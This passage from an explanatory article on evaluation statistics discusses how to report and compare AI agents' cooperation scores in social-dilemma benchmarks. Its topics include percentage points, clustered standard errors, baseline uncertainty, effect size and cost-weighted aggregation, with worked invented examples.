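| A scores higher than B | Yes | Yes, within one game | Yes: moving the baselines keeps the order | Yes, within one pool | Yes, for single marks or medians |
| A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C | Yes, in percentage points | Yes: all gaps change by the same factor | Yes: all gaps change by the same factor | Yes, in log-odds | No: steps may be unequal |
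| A is twice B | Yes, in moves | No: the zero is arbitrary | Relative: twice the gain over the lower baseline | No: the zero is a convention | No: only order counts |
| A improved by 30% | Yes, if it means per cent and not points | No: the zero is arbitrary | Relative: 30% more gain over the lower baseline | No: the zero is a convention | No: only order counts |
| The average across games is higher | Yes, for stated weights | No: each game has its own unit | Relative: the baselines set each game's weight | Yes, if every game uses the same unit | No: numbering can reverse it |

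The first column applies only to a rate that describes moves, and the last column applies to a rate used as a sign of disposition. Payoffs in fish or dollars support the first four claims, and also the fifth if every game's payoffs are in the same resource.

### Per cent and percentage points

"Improved by 30%" can mean a relative increase of 30 per cent or a rise of 30 percentage points. If the cooperation rate starts at 40 per cent, the first takes it to 52 per cent and the second to 70 per cent. Even careful writers blur the two. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) writes the gap between two fictional models that score 65.5 and 63.0 per cent as "+2.5%", although 65.5 is 4 per cent more than 63.0. The simplest remedy is to give both rates.

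A percentage change also needs a defensible zero. Roberts and colleagues imagine a policy that aims to delay the date by which a place has had 100 days of bad air. If the date moves from 30 June to 19 July, it is about 10 per cent later counting from 1 January, but only 7 per cent later counting from 1 October, when the US government's financial year begins. Similarly, the figure in "The new prompt raised payoffs by 30 per cent" depends on an arbitrary zero unless the payoffs have a natural one.

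### What to publish with a score

Readers can check a comparison only if they have more than the final scores. An evaluator should publish:

- the raw outcomes, meaning the moves and payoffs from every round
- both baselines, with their margins of error if someone had to measure them
- the co-players, and how often each agent met each of them
- the number of opportunities each agent had to cooperate
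- the aggregation rule, including the weights given to rounds, games and co-players
- the results under other defensible baselines.

A score can measure different abilities depending on the co-players. In the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues used resident mode, where the submitted agent was in the majority, partly to test whether its cooperation could withstand a few uncooperative characters. They used visitor mode with cooperative characters to test whether an agent could recognise and adopt the group's existing norms. An agent could do well in one mode and badly in the other, and an average of the two scores would not show which.

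Even within one game, a cooperation score depends on how the rounds are weighted. Tewolde and colleagues told models in repeated games that each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. To avoid the noise of random endings, they always ran 15 rounds and gave each round 0.8 times the weight of the one before. They criticise recent studies that take a plain average instead, because the score then no longer matches the game described to the model. An agent that cooperates for five rounds and then defects for ten has a cooperation rate of 33 per cent with equal weights and 70 per cent with the decreasing weights.

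Changing the baselines can also affect an average across games, because it changes each game's weight. In an earlier example, two invented agents played CoopEval's games and averaged 0.65 and 0.525 when zero was the payoff from universal defection. If zero is instead the lowest payoff that any player can get in each game, they average 0.80 and 0.745. The first agent still leads, but by less than half as much.

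### Counting independent results

Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions, but from only six models and four games. Decisions by the same model in the same game tend to be alike, so each additional decision adds less information than an independent one would. Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters.

Miller recommends a standard error that allows for them. For *n* results with an average of *s̄*,

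clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different results *i* and *j* from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

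In an extreme invented case, an agent plays 100 rounds in each of ten games. It always cooperates in six games and always defects in the other four, so its cooperation rate is 60 per cent. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if we treat the 1,000 rounds as independent, but about 15 points if we treat each game as a single observation.

The right clusters depend on the claim. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture. In CoopEval, the margins for single games match the standard error over three repetitions, while those for the overall averages match the standard error over the four games. These support different conclusions about contracts and repetition, whose normalised averages differ by 0.21:

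- For these four games and six models, the standard error of the lead is about 0.014, so contracts almost certainly did better on average.
- For social dilemmas in general, the four games are the sample, and the standard error is about 0.14. The lead could then easily be due to the choice of games. In the Trust Game, repetition did better, with 9.31 points to 8.67.

The evidence that contracts do better than no mechanism is much stronger. The advantage averages 0.73, and even with only four games, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.87. However, that interval is based on treating the games as a random sample of social dilemmas, and the researchers chose them deliberately.

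More repetitions would not solve this problem. In one of Miller's examples, where the difficulty of questions varies evenly, asking each question repeatedly removes at most two-thirds of the variance in the average score. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only new questions reduce it. Likewise, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fourth time would not reduce the variance that comes from testing only six models.

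Each match belongs to the cluster of every model that played in it, so the clusters overlap. A rough check is to recalculate the result with one model or one game left out at a time. The lead of contracts over repetition falls to 0.11 without the Public Goods Game and rises to 0.32 without the Trust Game.

When two agents have played the same games, Miller advises calculating the difference between their scores in each game, then averaging those differences. This usually reduces the error, because a game that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for the other. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends alternatives, including Bayesian methods.

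### Errors in the baselines

An evaluator who had to measure the baselines can calculate how much their errors add to the uncertainty of a normalised score. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two independent scores as √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²). A normalised score is a ratio of two differences, which Miller does not cover, but the usual approximation for small, independent errors gives

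SE(*z*) ≈ √(SE(*x*)² + (1 − *z*)² SE(*L*)² + *z*² SE(*U*)²) / (*U* − *L*)

where *x* is the raw score, *L* and *U* are the baselines and *z* is the normalised score. The lower baseline matters most for scores near 0 and the upper baseline for scores near 1.

Suppose an agent averages 64 points, the baselines are 40 and 80, and each of the three figures has a standard error of 2. The normalised score is 24/40 = 0.6, and its standard error is

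√(4 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.36 × 4) / 40 ≈ 0.062

Treating the baselines as exact would give a standard error of 2/40 = 0.05. If the baselines were 58 and 68 instead, the score would still be 0.6, but its standard error would be about 0.25. The approximation is poor when the gap between the baselines is that small, so it would be safer to resample the data many times, recalculating the baselines and the score each time.

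When two agents are scored against the same baselines, any error in the baselines affects both scores, so combining the agents' separate standard errors overstates the uncertainty in the difference. If a second agent averages 60 points in the first example, its normalised score is 0.5. The difference of 0.1 between the two agents has a standard error of about 0.071, but combining their separate standard errors would give 0.087.

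### Significance and size

A statistically significant difference may have no meaningful size. Suppose a judge's marks average 3.9 for one agent and 3.4 for another, and a test that uses only the order of the marks shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator can report that the first agent tends to get higher marks. But the size of the gap, half a mark, still depends on how the judge's scale is numbered, and running more episodes doesn't change that.

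One way to measure the size of a difference uses only the order of the marks. We pair every episode from one agent with every episode from the other, and count how often each agent has the higher mark. In the earlier example of two agents rated by a judge, the agent that volunteered help in three of its four episodes has the higher mark in 75 per cent of pairings, whatever numbers we give the marks, as long as the numbers keep the same order.

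A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. With enough independent rounds, an evaluator could show that an agent that cooperates in 80.2 per cent of rounds is more cooperative than one that cooperates in 80.0 per cent, but few users would have reason to care.

### When one number is enough

Decision-makers may reasonably ask for a single number instead of a table of caveats, since a company has to choose one model. There are two good ways to meet this request.

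The first is to check whether one agent's results are better throughout the distribution. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) lists medians and other percentiles among the statistics that suit ordinal scales. The scores below are invented.

| Percentile of episodes | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 12 | 10 | 2 |
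| 25th | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 50th | 31 | 28 | 35 |
| 75th | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| 90th | 46 | 44 | 60 |

A scores at least as high as B at every percentile shown. If the same is true at all other percentiles, A has the higher average under any renumbering that keeps the scores in order. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose A over B, however much they value each step between scores. A and C are harder to compare because C does better in most episodes but much worse in its worst ones. An evaluator should also allow for chance in the highest and lowest percentiles, which depend on few episodes.

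The other way is to state the decision and weight each outcome. In another invented example, a company expects its agent to make 1,000 scheduling agreements and 100 budget agreements a year. A broken scheduling agreement costs $10 and a broken budget agreement costs $500.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agreements broken | 2% | 6% |
| Budget agreements broken | 8% | 4% |
| Simple average | 5% | 5% |
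| Expected cost per year | $4,200 | $2,600 |

The simple average doesn't distinguish the agents, but B has the lower expected cost. Since the cost is in dollars, it is also meaningful to say that A's failures would cost 1.6 times as much as B's. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them, and B remains the better choice unless a broken scheduling agreement costs more than $50.

Alistair Moffat, a computer scientist who studies search engines, made a broader case for using scores as plain numbers. According to Ferrante and colleagues, he argued that people may do arithmetic with a score, whatever its origins, if they can justify it by the real-world usefulness it represents. Ferrante and colleagues reply that he overlooks whether the conclusions would still hold under an equally legitimate choice of numbers. The company's costs meet both requirements, because they represent something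 the company cares about and changing the currency would not affect the comparison. A general "cooperation score" with no stated use would not meet even Moffat's requirement.

A score that suits one decision may not suit another. The US Air Quality Index reports only the worst of five pollutant scores, and Roberts and colleagues consider it useful to people deciding whether to exercise outdoors. But a policy that left one pollutant at 301 and the other four at 25 would score worse on the index than a policy that left all five at 300. Scoring an agent by its worst game would make sense for a company that could not survive one serious failure, but not for one that wants to minimise its total losses.
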